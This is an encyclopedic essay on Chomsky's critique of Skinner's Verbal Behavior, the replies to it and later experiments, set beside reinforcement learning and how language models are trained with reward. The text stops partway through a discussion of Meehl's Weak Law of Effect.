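# Chomsky's critique of Skinner and later disputes over reward maximization and language models

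## Reinforcement, reward and language models: the basic ideas

In B. F. Skinner's psychology, reinforcement is an event that follows an animal's or person's behaviour and makes it more likely to recur. Skinner, an American behaviourist, wanted to explain behaviour by causes an observer can see and change, without appeal to thoughts or intentions. His *Verbal Behavior* (1957) extended the idea of reinforcement to human speech. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) argued that reinforcement, stretched that far, is compatible with anything a speaker might say and so explains none of it. One may call this objection the vacuity charge.

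Similar arguments later arose about machines. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward, a numerical score. This is the reward-is-enough hypothesis. In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors dismissed ChatGPT, a program that writes fluent answers to questions. "Reinforcement" and "reward" have different meanings, and much of the confusion in these disputes comes from treating them as the same.

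### The lever and the pellet

The idea is older than Skinner. In 1898 the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in a box that opened only if the cat worked a latch. The cats tried all sorts of things at first, but over repeated trials they worked the latch sooner and sooner. In Thorndike's general statement of 1911, reproduced in Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect*, responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, while discomfort weakens the connection. Skinner kept the principle but dropped satisfaction because it can't be observed in an animal. In his version, the law of effect is only that responses grow stronger when reinforcement follows them.

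*A Brief Survey of Operant Behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014) gives Skinner's own account of his experiment with a rat. A hungry rat sits in a quiet box. For several days an automatic dispenser occasionally drops food into a tray, until the rat goes to the tray as soon as it hears the dispenser. The experimenter then raises a small lever so that it will move at a touch. When the rat touches it, the lever closes a circuit, the dispenser operates, and the rat eats. Almost at once the rat begins to press the lever fairly rapidly. If presses stop producing food, the rat eventually stops pressing, which Skinner called extinction. If presses produce food only while a light is on, the rat comes to press in the light and hardly ever in the dark.

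Skinner defined four terms from work with this box in a chapter of his 1953 textbook *Science and Human Behavior*, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2014) has put online. An *operant* is a class of responses that have the same effect on the environment. A single press of the lever at 2:15 is a response, which nobody can predict or control once it has happened. Pressing the lever, with either paw and any amount of force, is an operant, and scientists can predict how often it will occur.

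A *reinforcer* is anything that makes an operant more frequent by following it. Skinner defined it only by this effect: "the only defining characteristic of a reinforcing stimulus is that it reinforces." To test whether an event is a reinforcer for a particular animal under particular conditions, one measures how often the animal makes a response, arranges for the event to follow that response, and measures again. Skinner wrote that classifying events by their effects is harmless, but that it would be circular to then say an event strengthened a response *because* it was reinforcing. The test keeps the classification separate from the explanation in the laboratory, but people usually don't run it elsewhere.

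A *secondary reinforcer* (Skinner usually said "conditioned reinforcer") gets its power by association with something that already reinforces. One example is the click of the food dispenser, which the rat hears before the food arrives. Skinner held that one click would have had an observable effect on pressing even if no food had come with it. This power fades if the food never comes again. Money is the standard human example. Because it has been paired with food, warmth and much else, it can reinforce behaviour whatever a person lacks at the moment.

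*Deprivation* is that lack, measured in hours without food or in lost body weight. Skinner distinguished it from reinforcement. In his account, a pigeon's hunger may not change how strongly food reinforces its behavior, but it does affect how often the pigeon performs what it has learned. A well-fed pigeon does little, even after a long history of reinforcement.

Everything in this scheme is a rate, a weight or a count of pellets. Chomsky called stimulus, response and reinforcement "relatively well defined" for the bar-pressing experiments, but he objected to how the terms were used outside the laboratory.

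### What Skinner wanted to do with speech

In *Verbal Behavior*, which took him 23 years to write, Skinner aimed to predict and control what people say from the speaker's present environment and history of reinforcement. He defined verbal behaviour as behaviour reinforced through the mediation of other persons. Asking for water is verbal because the speaker gets it only if a listener acts, whereas a thirsty man who turns on a tap gets water directly. The definition is broad enough to include clapping for a servant and the movement of a telegraphist's wrist.

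Skinner's unit of analysis is the verbal operant, a form of words together with the conditions that control it. The same dictionary word can therefore be more than one operant. *Fast* said of a runner and *fast* said of a knot that holds are different operants because different circumstances evoke them. Each operant has a strength, the probability that the speaker will emit it in given circumstances. Skinner inferred strength from energy, speed and repetition (a loud "NO!", or "No! No! No!"), but he warned that these signs do not always agree.

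Skinner's account does not use meanings, ideas or intentions to explain what people say. He argued that paraphrasing a remark does not explain why someone made it. Whatever people refer to when they talk of meaning should, in his view, be found among the conditions under which the remark is made, which an investigator might measure and alter.

Skinner made little use of experimental results in *Verbal Behavior*. He described the book as "an exercise in interpretation", an orderly arrangement of familiar facts about talk in terms that had proved useful in experiments with rats and pigeons. It gives reasons to think that the laboratory principles apply to conversation, but does not report that anyone has used them to predict one. Chomsky thought that the principles did not extend that far, and that Skinner had treated the contribution of the learner as trivial. This contribution is whatever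 the learner brings to experience, such as innate structure, that shapes what it learns.

### Reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that took its name and part of its inspiration from this psychology. It divides the world into an *agent* and an *environment*. The agent is a system that receives observations and produces actions; the term doesn't imply that the system has wishes or awareness. The environment is everything else. Silver and colleagues count only the decision-making part of a system as the agent, so a robot's own body belongs to its environment.

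Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), illustrates reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The thermostat is the agent, and the room and heater are the environment. At each step the thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heater on or off. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, here 1 if the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 if it isn't. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation, such as "on below 70, otherwise off". The thermostat starts with a nearly random policy, and the learning procedure adjusts it by trial and error towards one that collects more reward.

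What counts is reward over time, the *cumulative reward*. The usual objective is to find the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $r$ is the reward and $T$ is the number of steps. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over any randomness. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

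Suppose the room starts at 65°F, gains a degree per step with the heater on and loses a degree with it off. Over ten steps, the policy "on below 70" earns nothing for the first three and 1 for each step after that, a total of 7. "Always on" earns the same at first but then overheats the room, and its total is 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the totals shrink to about 3.8 and 3.0, so "on below 70" still scores higher. The formula only defines the problem, and whether a particular trained policy solves it is an empirical question about that policy.

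A reward defines what counts as success, whereas reinforcement is an effect that somebody has to observe. An engineer writes down the thermostat's reward before the thermostat has done anything, and the reward is still 1 if a bug in the learning procedure leaves the policy unchanged. A pellet that left the rat's behaviour unchanged would not be a reinforcer. The rat also stops pressing when the payoffs end, but an engineer can switch off the learning procedure, discard the reward and keep the policy running for years. Still, where the procedure works, it makes rewarded actions more probable, and to that extent it is an engineered version of the law of effect.

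### How a language model is made

A language model is a large neural network that assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers usually build a language model in three stages and use reward only in the last.

The first is *pretraining*. The training program takes a passage from a huge corpus, mostly web text, and has the model assign a probability to every token that could come next. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 1.6 if the model gave it 20% and about 0.1 if the model gave it 90%. The program repeats this across the whole corpus.

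A base model is very good at continuing text but not much use for answering questions. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about Jeb Bush, online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009, all of which might follow on a web page.

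In the second stage, which practitioners call instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen examples. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model on them with the same correction as before, except that usually only errors on the answer count. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for the field, used on the order of 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million, most of them generated by other models.

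The next stage is *reward training*. The model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, each answer receives a score, and a reinforcement learning procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score can come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In mathematics or programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests.

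The set-up differs from the thermostat's in several ways. In the classic version, a whole answer counts as one action and gets one score, so there are no later rewards to discount. The policy also starts as the pretrained model rather than at random, and developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward if the policy drifts too far from that starting point. Reward training was a small part of the work at first. For DeepSeek R1, which popularized training on automatically checked answers, it took about 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. The share has been growing fast since, and Lambert describes current recipes with many more rounds than the three stages here.

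Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, does not condition the model as Skinner thought parents and neighbours condition a child, because it contains no reward in his sense. The model does nothing that could have consequences, since the passage already exists and its next token is the same whatever the model favoured. The correction gives the right answer instead of scoring an attempt. One can call a smaller error a "reward", but it is not an event that follows a response and makes it recur. Training a model to imitate examples also involves no reward in this sense. People chose the examples, so human approval has shaped the data, but no approval follows anything the model itself produced.

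Skinner came close to this case when he discussed word association. An American who hears "red, white..." is likely to reply "blue". Skinner attributed such links to "contiguous usage", the fact that certain words tend to occur together. Pretraining also relies on words occurring together, but without the reinforcing event that Skinner said a proper account of any particular link would have to identify.

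Reward training fits Skinner's vocabulary better, since the model emits something and a consequence changes the odds of its recurring. But the consequence acts on a system that can already produce fluent text on almost any subject, so earlier training is by then a large part of the learner's contribution.

### Three questions

People who argue about Skinner, reward and chatbots are often answering different questions. One is whether a theory is testable. The claim that food pellets reinforce lever-pressing in hungry rats is testable, because a hungry rat that got pellets for pressing and pressed no more than before would count against it. The vacuity charge is that no remark by any speaker could count against Skinner's account of language in that way. This charge is about the theory's testability, so it would stand even if children did learn to talk by reinforcement.

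We can find out whether a training method can produce an ability by trying it. Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every move before the end, and that discovered new opening sequences. Its success shows that this method can produce skill at Go, but not whether all intelligence serves reward, or whether that proposal is even testable. A failure would have shown less, because a method that fails in one design may work in another.

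Whether the resulting system resembles a human mind is a separate question, and its correct answers are weak evidence that it does. Skinner remarked that Thorndike's cat ended up solving its problem as well as a reasoning human would, though more slowly, and Thorndike's point was that the cat need not have reasoned at all. Judging resemblance requires looking at how a system learned, how much experience it learned from, and what it gets wrong. People who cite a fluent chatbot as a refutation of Chomsky's 1959 review confuse what a method can produce with whether Skinner's theory had content. Critics make the opposite mistake just as often when they show that chatbots do not learn as children do and conclude that there is something chatbots will never be able to do.

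## Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner and the replies to it

Chomsky agreed that one could look for the causes of speech in a speaker's history and surroundings. He wrote that anyone who wants to explain behaviour without knowing how the brain works has only a record of what has happened to the organism and what it now does, and must work out how its behaviour depends on that history. He disagreed with Skinner about how simple that dependence could be. Chomsky took *Verbal Behavior* to claim that present stimuli and past reinforcement determine nearly everything people say, and that the speaker adds almost nothing. He answered that the claim had no definite content, that animals and children learn without reinforcement, and that nobody can explain how people understand new sentences without studying what the learner contributes.

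Skinner recalled that he received a 55-page typescript of Chomsky's review in 1958 from someone he had never heard of, and that he stopped reading after half a dozen pages because he thought it missed the point of his book (quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 26*, 2023). The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale published the first full rebuttal in 1970. *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Palmer, 2006) summarizes that rebuttal and adds to it. Palmer works in Skinner's tradition and calls himself a partisan.

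### The vacuity charge

The vacuity charge is a dilemma about what Skinner's words mean outside the laboratory. Its steps are these:

1. "Stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have fairly clear meanings in experiments on lever-pressing.
2. With those meanings, the words apply to almost nothing that people say.
3. With meanings loose enough to cover ordinary talk, the words only stand in for everyday ones such as "wants", "likes" and "refers to".
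4. Replacing an everyday word with a technical one explains nothing.

Whether Skinner's terms are read strictly or loosely, the experiments do not support his account of speech. Chomsky thought the book looked scientific because Skinner used the strict meanings when he wanted rigour and the loose ones when he wanted scope.

Most of the review consists of examples. In the best known, someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", and Skinner says that "extremely subtle properties" of the picture control the remark. Chomsky asked what would follow if the viewer had instead said "Tilted", "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" For each remark, Skinner could name another property of the picture, because a picture has as many properties as there are ways to describe it. He could therefore always find a stimulus, but only after the viewer had spoken. In the rat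 experiment, by contrast, the experimenter switches on the light before the rat presses the lever, and can record that it was on even if the rat does nothing.

Chomsky raised a similar objection about proper names. Skinner treated a name as a response under the control of a particular person or thing. Chomsky replied that he had often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without having met the man or seen the city. Skinner also held that a stimulus controls a response by making it more probable, yet people are not especially likely to say a friend's full name when the friend is present. Chomsky concluded that "control" was a misleading paraphrase of "refer to".

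Chomsky was less fair about "strength", Skinner's term for the probability of a response. Skinner wrote that scientists confirm a statement by generating further variables that increase its probability. Chomsky said that, taken literally, this means one could confirm a theory by training machine guns on a crowd told to shout it. Palmer calls this reading deliberately obtuse. In the same passage, Skinner made confirmation depend on the listener's history with the kind of evidence offered and on how reliable the speakers are. Palmer is right that this removes the absurdity, but it does so by using reliability and evidence, two of the ordinary notions that "strength" was supposed to improve on.

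The charge matters most for reinforcement. Skinner defined a reinforcer only by its strengthening effect. With that definition, his law of effect becomes "a response grows stronger if something that strengthens it follows", which is true whatever any animal does. Chomsky thought the definition perfectly good for Skinner's research on schedules of reinforcement, where the experimenter already knows that food is a reinforcer and studies how its timing affects the rate of lever pressing. The definition doesn't help anyone identify the reinforcers in a conversation.

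A different claim, that nothing is learned *without* reinforcement, could still have content, since it would rule out learning where no reinforcer is present. So Chomsky looked at what Skinner counted as a reinforcer. In Skinner's account, a child who imitates an aeroplane reinforces himself automatically, and a writer is reinforced by readers who will live centuries later. People find it reinforcing to describe things that would be reinforcing if they happened, or to "hear" their own name when nobody has spoken it. On this usage the reinforcer need not reach the person or even exist, because imagining or hoping for it is enough. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become a cover term for "X wants Y", "X likes Y" and "X wishes that Y were the case", and blurred the differences between them.

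Chomsky also objected to Skinner's use of deprivation. Skinner called a request or command a *mand*, a verbal operant reinforced by a characteristic consequence and therefore controlled by the speaker's deprivation. On this account, someone who says "Pass the salt" must be deprived of salt. An experimenter can measure a rat's deprivation by the hours since its last meal, but the only evidence that a diner is deprived of salt is the request itself, and everyone is always going without countless things they don't ask for. Chomsky added that a speaker could apparently respond properly to "Your money or your life" only after a history of being killed. This is more of a joke than an argument, since milder threats could supply the necessary history.

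Chomsky made the charge most sharply in his thirtieth footnote. A child watches an adult use a comb and then, without instruction, tries to comb his own hair. Skinner can say that the child finds combing reinforcing, or that it is reinforcing to behave like a person who is reinforcing. He could explain anything else the child might have done in the same way. Chomsky concluded that no experiments already done, "nor any conceivable others", could cast doubt on the claim that behaviour requires reinforcement, because something always accompanies behaviour and a follower of Skinner can call it reinforcement.

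Chomsky allowed that the strict meaning of "reinforcement" applied to speech in several dozen experiments, where an identifiable event followed an identifiable response and made it more frequent. The experimenter said "right" or "good" whenever a person produced a certain kind of response, such as a plural noun. In most of the experiments, the person went on to produce more such responses, usually without noticing. Chomsky thought it far from obvious what this revealed about normal conversation.

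### Interpretation and the burden of proof

MacCorquodale agreed that *Verbal Behavior* was an untested hypothesis but denied that this made it wrong. He thought Chomsky's only real reason for thinking that the laboratory terms did not apply to speech was that life and the laboratory might differ, as if each had its own laws. MacCorquodale found it simpler to assume that the principles hold everywhere until someone finds an exception. This assumption would put the burden of proof on Chomsky.

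Palmer's defence starts from Skinner's own description of the book as interpretation. Scientists can bring only a few natural events under experimental control, and they explain the rest by extending principles established elsewhere. Skinner compared his method to astronomy, most of which applies laboratory principles to bodies nobody can experiment on. Palmer argues that Chomsky's dilemma would also require rejecting Newton's laws of motion, which look false outside the laboratory if taken literally and look like craftsmen's rules of thumb if taken as metaphor.

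Newton's terms, however, keep their meaning outside the laboratory. An astronomer can measure a planet's position and speed, calculate where it will be next month, and check the prediction. But nobody can measure the stimulus for "Dutch" before the viewer says "Dutch". MacCorquodale's presumption that laws are general faces the same problem, because a law can hold for conversation only if we can tell which events in the conversation it describes.

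Chomsky's only published answer to MacCorquodale was a 1973 footnote, which Palmer reprints in full. In it, Chomsky argued that Skinner's statements, taken literally, are either "false on the face of it" or vacuous, and that MacCorquodale had defended them by supplying vacuous readings. He added that he had not been trying to disprove Skinner with data. Palmer leaves readers to decide whether the footnote answers MacCorquodale, and reports that cognitive scientists said almost nothing more on the subject for thirty years.

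The two sides did not get equal hearings. *Language*, the linguistics journal that published the review, rejected MacCorquodale's reply, which then appeared in a behaviourist journal that few outsiders read. In 2024 *Language* reprinted the review as *Verbal behavior by B. F. Skinner (review)*. *Skinner and Chomsky thirty years later*, a historical study, attributes the eclipse of Skinner's book partly to intellectual taste and the legacy of the 1960s. If that is right, the review's reputation is poor evidence of whether its arguments were sound.

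MacCorquodale made a better point about multiple causes. Chomsky often wrote as though Skinner's stimulus for a remark had to be its only cause and always sufficient to produce it. Skinner said throughout the book that many variables act together, but Chomsky never mentions this in the review. In Palmer's example, someone tells a joke that gets a laugh but doesn't repeat it to the same people, because they have now heard it. According to Palmer, the laugh still reinforces telling the joke, by making the teller more likely to tell it to people who haven't heard it.

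That prediction is testable and has content because Palmer says in advance which variable matters and where its effect will appear. Skinner seldom did this for the remarks he interpreted. If nobody specifies these things in advance, appealing to multiple causes makes the vacuity problem worse, because when a critic shows that one variable fails to predict a remark, a defender can always reply that others were at work.

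### Learning without reward

Chomsky's second argument is about evidence. He reasoned that the claim "reinforcement is necessary for learning" is testable only if psychologists can identify reinforcement without first checking whether learning took place. They most often did so using drive reduction, the idea that an event reinforces by reducing a need such as hunger. But animals learn even when no such need has been reduced, so by this definition the claim is testable but false.

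In Blodgett's classic experiment, rats explored a maze without getting any food. When food was introduced, their errors fell markedly compared with those of rats that had not explored, so they had apparently learned the layout without reward. Psychologists call this latent learning, because it doesn't show in behaviour until there is a reason to use it. Drive-reduction theorists replied that exploring had satisfied an exploratory drive, and that errors had already begun to fall slightly before the food was introduced. Chomsky acknowledged that later experiments of this kind gave somewhat conflicting results. He relied on Ernest Hilgard's 1956 survey of learning theory, which concluded that latent learning undoubtedly occurs under appropriate circumstances.

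Other experiments replaced food with something interesting. Robert Butler's monkeys learned to tell objects apart, and continued to do it well, with thirty seconds of looking out of a window as their only reward. Harry Harlow and his colleagues found that monkeys would solve fairly complex mechanical puzzles simply placed in their cages. Rats learned to choose the arm of a maze that led to another, more complicated maze. A drive theorist could explain each result by adding a drive for curiosity or manipulation, but Chomsky objected that the only evidence for such drives was the learning they were meant to explain. One theorist had remarked that an ingenious drive theorist could always find some fragment of fear or frustration that the experiment had reduced. Chomsky replied that an ingenious believer in phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, could have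 defended that theory in the same way.

Blodgett's experiment is harder to reconcile with the law of effect than Butler's. In Butler's experiment, the view from the window followed a correct choice and kept the monkeys choosing correctly, so it is a reinforcer by Skinner's own test. The result counts against theories that trace all reward to needs such as hunger and thirst, but it fits the law of effect. Blodgett's rats received nothing for a right turn while they explored, so a defender of the law must say that something about exploring was reinforcing.

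Imprinting is even harder to explain by the law of effect. Some birds that are exposed to an object or animal at a critical early age later direct complex patterns of behaviour towards things of that kind. In Julian Jaynes's 1956 laboratory study, young birds followed a moving object without any observable reward and rapidly came to prefer it to others. Chomsky also cited the zoologist W. H. Thorpe on songbirds that learn some features of their species' song before they can produce any full song. This is a problem for the law of effect in a way that the monkey example is not, because the birds learned these features before they had produced the song that a consequence would have to follow.

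Another of Chomsky's examples from birds applies to Skinner's whole method of interpretation. A nestling thrush first gapes when something jars the nest, and later only at a moving object of a certain size, shape and position, aiming at the part that corresponds to the parent's head. The evidence suggested that this response matures without learning, even though one could easily write a story in which food gradually shaped it, and could probably train rats to do something similar. Showing that a history of reinforcement is plausible doesn't show that it occurred, and Skinner's account of conversation consisted mostly of such histories.

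Chomsky's evidence about children came only from everyday observation. He noted that a child of immigrants picks up the new language from other children in the street, down to the last detail of pronunciation, while the parents keep making mistakes despite wanting to learn and practising hard. Children also get vocabulary and a feel for sentences from television and from listening to adults. Chomsky took this to refute the idea that children learn to talk only through "meticulous care" by adults who reinforce the right forms. He listed reinforcement among the important factors, along with casual observation, curiosity, imitation and the child's capacity to generalize, but he thought nobody knew how they interact. Textbook accounts tend to be simpler. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* notes that they often present the debate as if Chomsky had won, though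 it also grants that Skinner overstated his case.

### Can the claim be both empty and false?

Skinner's claim cannot be both vacuous and refuted by Blodgett's experiment with rats. A vacuous claim is compatible with every possible result, so no experiment could refute it.

Chomsky says outright that Skinner rejected drive reduction, and in the footnote about the comb he calls Skinner's silence on latent learning "perfectly appropriate". Such results are a problem only for people who mean something definite by reinforcement. From the animal evidence, he concludes only that nobody can hold that reinforcement is necessary for learning if they take it to be identifiable apart from the change in behaviour. The review is consistent so far, because its two arguments address different versions of the claim. Chomsky argues that Skinner's loose version is empty and that the drive-reduction theorists'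 strict version is false.

Chomsky's review is less careful about children. It attributes to "Skinner and others" the doctrine that slow, careful shaping by differential reinforcement (reinforcing some forms and not others) is absolutely necessary for language. That claim is definite enough that a child who learns by listening would count against it. But Chomsky had already quoted Skinner saying that a child alone in the nursery may reinforce himself by making sounds he has heard from others. Someone who believes this doesn't have to hold that parents must shape a child's speech carefully. Chomsky can argue that Skinner's claim is empty because it lets children reinforce themselves, or that children who learn by listening refute it, but he can't argue both about the same claim.

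Skinner is partly to blame, because he also wrote that differential reinforcement "shapes up all verbal forms", which sounds like a definite theory of what happens between parents and children. The fairest version of Chomsky's complaint is that Skinner moved between a testable theory and an untestable one. MacCorquodale's complaint that Chomsky misrepresented the book is also partly justified here, because the "meticulous training" that Chomsky cites comes from a 1941 book by Neal Miller and John Dollard.

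The dilemma also has a gap. Chomsky showed that drive reduction fails as a way of making reinforcement independent of learning, but he gave no argument that every other way must fail. A psychologist could, for instance, identify a reinforcer by its effect on one response and then predict its effect on a different one.

### New sentences and the contribution of the learner

The third argument starts from the fact that newspaper readers meet countless new sentences, understand them at once and notice small misprints. Chomsky held that these sentences do not resemble familiar ones in any simple way, whether in form, meaning or the statistics of their words, so people must recognize them by some other means. He proposed that each speaker has internalized a grammar, a system of rules that generates the sentences of the language much as axioms generate theorems. In his view, we recognize a new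 sentence because our grammar generates it, and we understand it partly by working out how the grammar does so.

Chomsky used examples to test Skinner's theory of grammar. In that theory, speakers begin with the main words and then add *autoclitics*, responses that modify or arrange their other responses. Someone who sees that Sam has rented a leaky boat starts with "rent", "boat", "leak" and "Sam", then supplies the order, the endings and the small words. The result is a set of key words in a grammatical frame. But "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "Marking papers can be a nuisance" have the same frame and different structures, as the verb shows when "can be" is replaced with "are" in the first and "is" in the second. "Sheep provide wool" has no endings or small words to serve as a frame, yet its three words make an English sentence only in that order.

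Behaviourists usually answered that speakers generalize from sentences they have heard. Chomsky thought this was true but useless. A learner who has heard "Struggling artists are a nuisance" could generalize to "Marking papers are a nuisance", since the words have the same endings. English speakers don't, and saying that they generalize doesn't explain why they do so in one way and not the other. Chomsky wrote that nobody has ever doubted that new sentences are in some way similar to old ones, and that the only interesting question is which similarity counts. Fred Keller and William Schoenfeld's 1950 textbook, written under Skinner's influence, had defined two stimuli as similar when people make the same sort of response to them. On that definition, the principle that people respond alike to similar stimuli is as much a tautology as the law of effect.

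Chomsky then wrote that all children acquire comparable grammars of great complexity in a short time and largely regardless of intelligence, which suggests that human beings are "somehow specially designed" to do this. The review gives no measurements of how much children hear or how quickly they learn to support this. Chomsky was also more cautious than his reputation suggests. He said that the child's ways of handling information might be largely innate, or might develop through learning or the maturing of the nervous system, and that no evidence or argument yet supported any specific claim about how much comes from environmental feedback and how much from the learner. The argument shows that Skinner's account is missing something, but not that the missing thing is an inborn grammar.

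MacCorquodale replied that psychologists don't need to know about internal structure. He argued that people predict complex behaviour all the time without such knowledge, and that knowing the mechanism would not make a law connecting circumstances to speech any truer. An earlier defender, William Wiest, had argued in 1967 that behaviourists must explain regularities in speech, but that internalized rules are only one theory of those regularities. Wiest's point is sound, and it applies to any inferred mechanism. MacCorquodale's argument would be stronger if behaviourists had had laws that predicted which new sentences a speaker would accept, but they relied on the term "generalization", which Chomsky was asking them to define.

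### What later experiments tested

Skinner's book eventually produced research. In a 2017 paper, Petursdottir and Devine counted 369 peer-reviewed experiments and observational studies from 2005 to 2016 that used Skinner's terms for at least one thing the researchers measured or manipulated. The count therefore measures how widely researchers used his vocabulary, and it would include studies that went against Skinner. Before 2005, fewer than five such studies had appeared a year.

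Petursdottir (2018), in *The Current Status of the Experimental Analysis of Verbal Behavior*, sorted the 369 by subject. Three-quarters were applied work, most of it aimed at helping children with autism or other developmental conditions to speak. In 113 of them, researchers used reinforcement to teach or extend requests, names for things (Skinner's *tacts*) or verbal replies to other people's words. Palmer cites earlier work of this kind to rebut Chomsky's remark in an interview that the usefulness of the behavioural approach to language was "precisely zero", and Chomsky was wrong on that point. But Palmer concedes that successful therapy doesn't bear directly on the arguments of the review, since a method that helps a child who is not learning to talk may not be how other children learn.

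Some of the research did test Skinner's theory. He held that asking for water and naming water are separate operants even though the word is the same, so a child who has learned one may not be able to do the other. This prediction could turn out to be false, so at least this part of Skinner's scheme escapes the charge of vacuity. Fourteen studies examined the prediction, and a review of them found tentative support but also serious problems with their methods.

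But those fourteen belong to a larger group of 83 studies that looked for responses appearing without direct reinforcement, and the researchers often found them. Children who learned to name things could then answer questions about them that nobody had taught them to answer. In a few studies, the experimenters reinforced nothing. Participants repeatedly saw a picture and heard a word together, and afterwards produced the name themselves. The effect isn't reliable in all circumstances, but it resembles what Chomsky said about children who learn by listening, and researchers in Skinner's own tradition found it. Petursdottir writes that a behavioural theory must explain these cases to compete with theories that appeal to mental representations. She adds that Skinner's idea of multiple causes can accommodate a variety of explanations, as long as they are behavioural. She means this as a strength,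 but Chomsky was complaining about a theory that could absorb whichever explanation turned out to be right.

Only eleven of the studies, or 3%, dealt mainly with grammar or autoclitics. Some taught children to use prepositions or the passive voice, and one trained pigeons to make responses that worked rather like "definitely" and "maybe". Petursdottir herself asks how much the recent work has added to what psychologists knew decades ago, namely that speech responds to social reinforcement and that teachers can use this. None of this work shows which similarity a speaker relies on when judging a new sentence.

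### From Skinner to empiricism, and back to Skinner

When an anthology reprinted the review in 1967, Chomsky added a preface saying he had meant it as a critique of behaviourist speculation about the higher mental processes, not specifically of Skinner's views on language. He now preferred to call such speculation "empiricist", after the broad tradition in philosophy and psychology that traces knowledge mainly to experience. He had chosen Skinner as its most careful representative, and he regarded *Verbal Behavior* as in effect a *reductio ad absurdum* of its assumptions. He also wished he had been less hesitant about his own alternative, which he now connected to an older rationalist tradition.

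The preface extends the conclusion from Skinner's book to empiricism as a whole but adds very little argument. The extension requires the premise that no empiricist could do better than Skinner, and Chomsky's support for it is that he does not see how Skinner's proposals could be substantially improved. Only one of the three arguments applies to empiricism in general. The vacuity charge depends on how Skinner used particular words, so it has no force against an empiricist who specifies exactly what the learner receives and how the learner changes as a result. The animal evidence concerns reward, and an empiricist can hold that people learn from experience without reward. The argument about new sentences does apply, as a demand to say how the learner generalizes. An empiricist who answers with a definite procedure has made a proposal that experiments can test. Chomsky repeated the wider objection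 in 2023, against machines that learn by such procedures.

Skinner's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* proposed that a technology of behaviour should take over much of what people leave to free choice. In *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, Chomsky (1971) repeated the dilemma from his 1959 review, arguing that the book's claims are clearly false if read literally and otherwise are "merely a poor substitute for ordinary usage". Skinner had suggested, for example, that "You should read *David Copperfield*" means "You will be reinforced if you read *David Copperfield*". Chomsky replied that this can only mean that you will enjoy it, and that nothing psychologists know about schedules of reinforcement applies to enjoying a novel. He also argued that because Skinner's science of human behaviour is empty, it is as congenial to a libertarian as to a fascist, and gives no scientific authority to anyone's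 plan for society.

The essay also criticises Skinner's description of persuasion as pointing to stimuli associated with good consequences. If that were all, Chomsky wrote, an argument would keep its force with its steps in random order. This objection holds, since Skinner's only account of what makes a conclusion follow from its premises was a reference to a longer "verbal history". An earlier argument in the essay is weaker. Chomsky claimed that reading Skinner's book could reinforce only the behaviour that led to reading it, and so could not make anyone favour behavioural technology. But Skinner's system allows influences other than consequences, and a book might signal that certain behaviour will be reinforced, as the light does in the rat's box.

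Chomsky also discussed internal structure, on which MacCorquodale had challenged him. He argued that an engineer who can observe only the inputs and outputs of an unfamiliar device will form a theory of its internal states and test it against further observations. Skinner ruled out such theories before anyone had tried them, a restriction that Chomsky thought no physical scientist would accept.

Skinner did read some of this essay, and he answered one passage directly. He had written that a fascinating hobby is reinforcing. Chomsky said that he was "surely not claiming" that the behaviour leading to the hobby would become more probable, and must mean that people enjoy it. In a note that Palmer quotes, Skinner wrote that he was claiming precisely the first and did not mean the second. He chose the literal reading, which could turn out to be false. But if "reinforcing" means only "makes the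 behaviour that leads to it more probable", the statement describes the tendency of people who take up a fascinating hobby to go back to it, without explaining that tendency. To explain it, Skinner would have needed some evidence that the hobby is a reinforcer besides the fact that people keep returning to it.

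## How later psychology made reinforcement testable

Nine years before Chomsky's review, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, proposed testing claims about reinforcement by identifying a reinforcer from its effect on one response, then predicting its effect on others. Later experiments went against Meehl's version, and the accounts that replaced it made more exact predictions.

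### Meehl's sunflower seeds

Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, imagined a Martian scientist who knows nothing of hunger or pleasure and watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but eventually it nearly always turns right. The Martian notes everything that a right turn brings about: the rat twists its body to the right, comes closer to a green wall, to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus, and finds a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and discovers that only the seeds affect which way the rat turns, and that their effect depends heavily on how long ago the rat was fed.

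So far the Martian knows only that seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. But seeds also strengthen chain-pulling, lever-pressing and marble-rolling, and other reinforcers work across just as many responses. Meehl generalized this to all reinforcers and called it the Weak Law of Effect. Under this law, an event that strengthens one response will strengthen any other response the animal can learn. To refute it, an experimenter would have to find an event that strengthens one response but not another that the animal can demonstrably learn.

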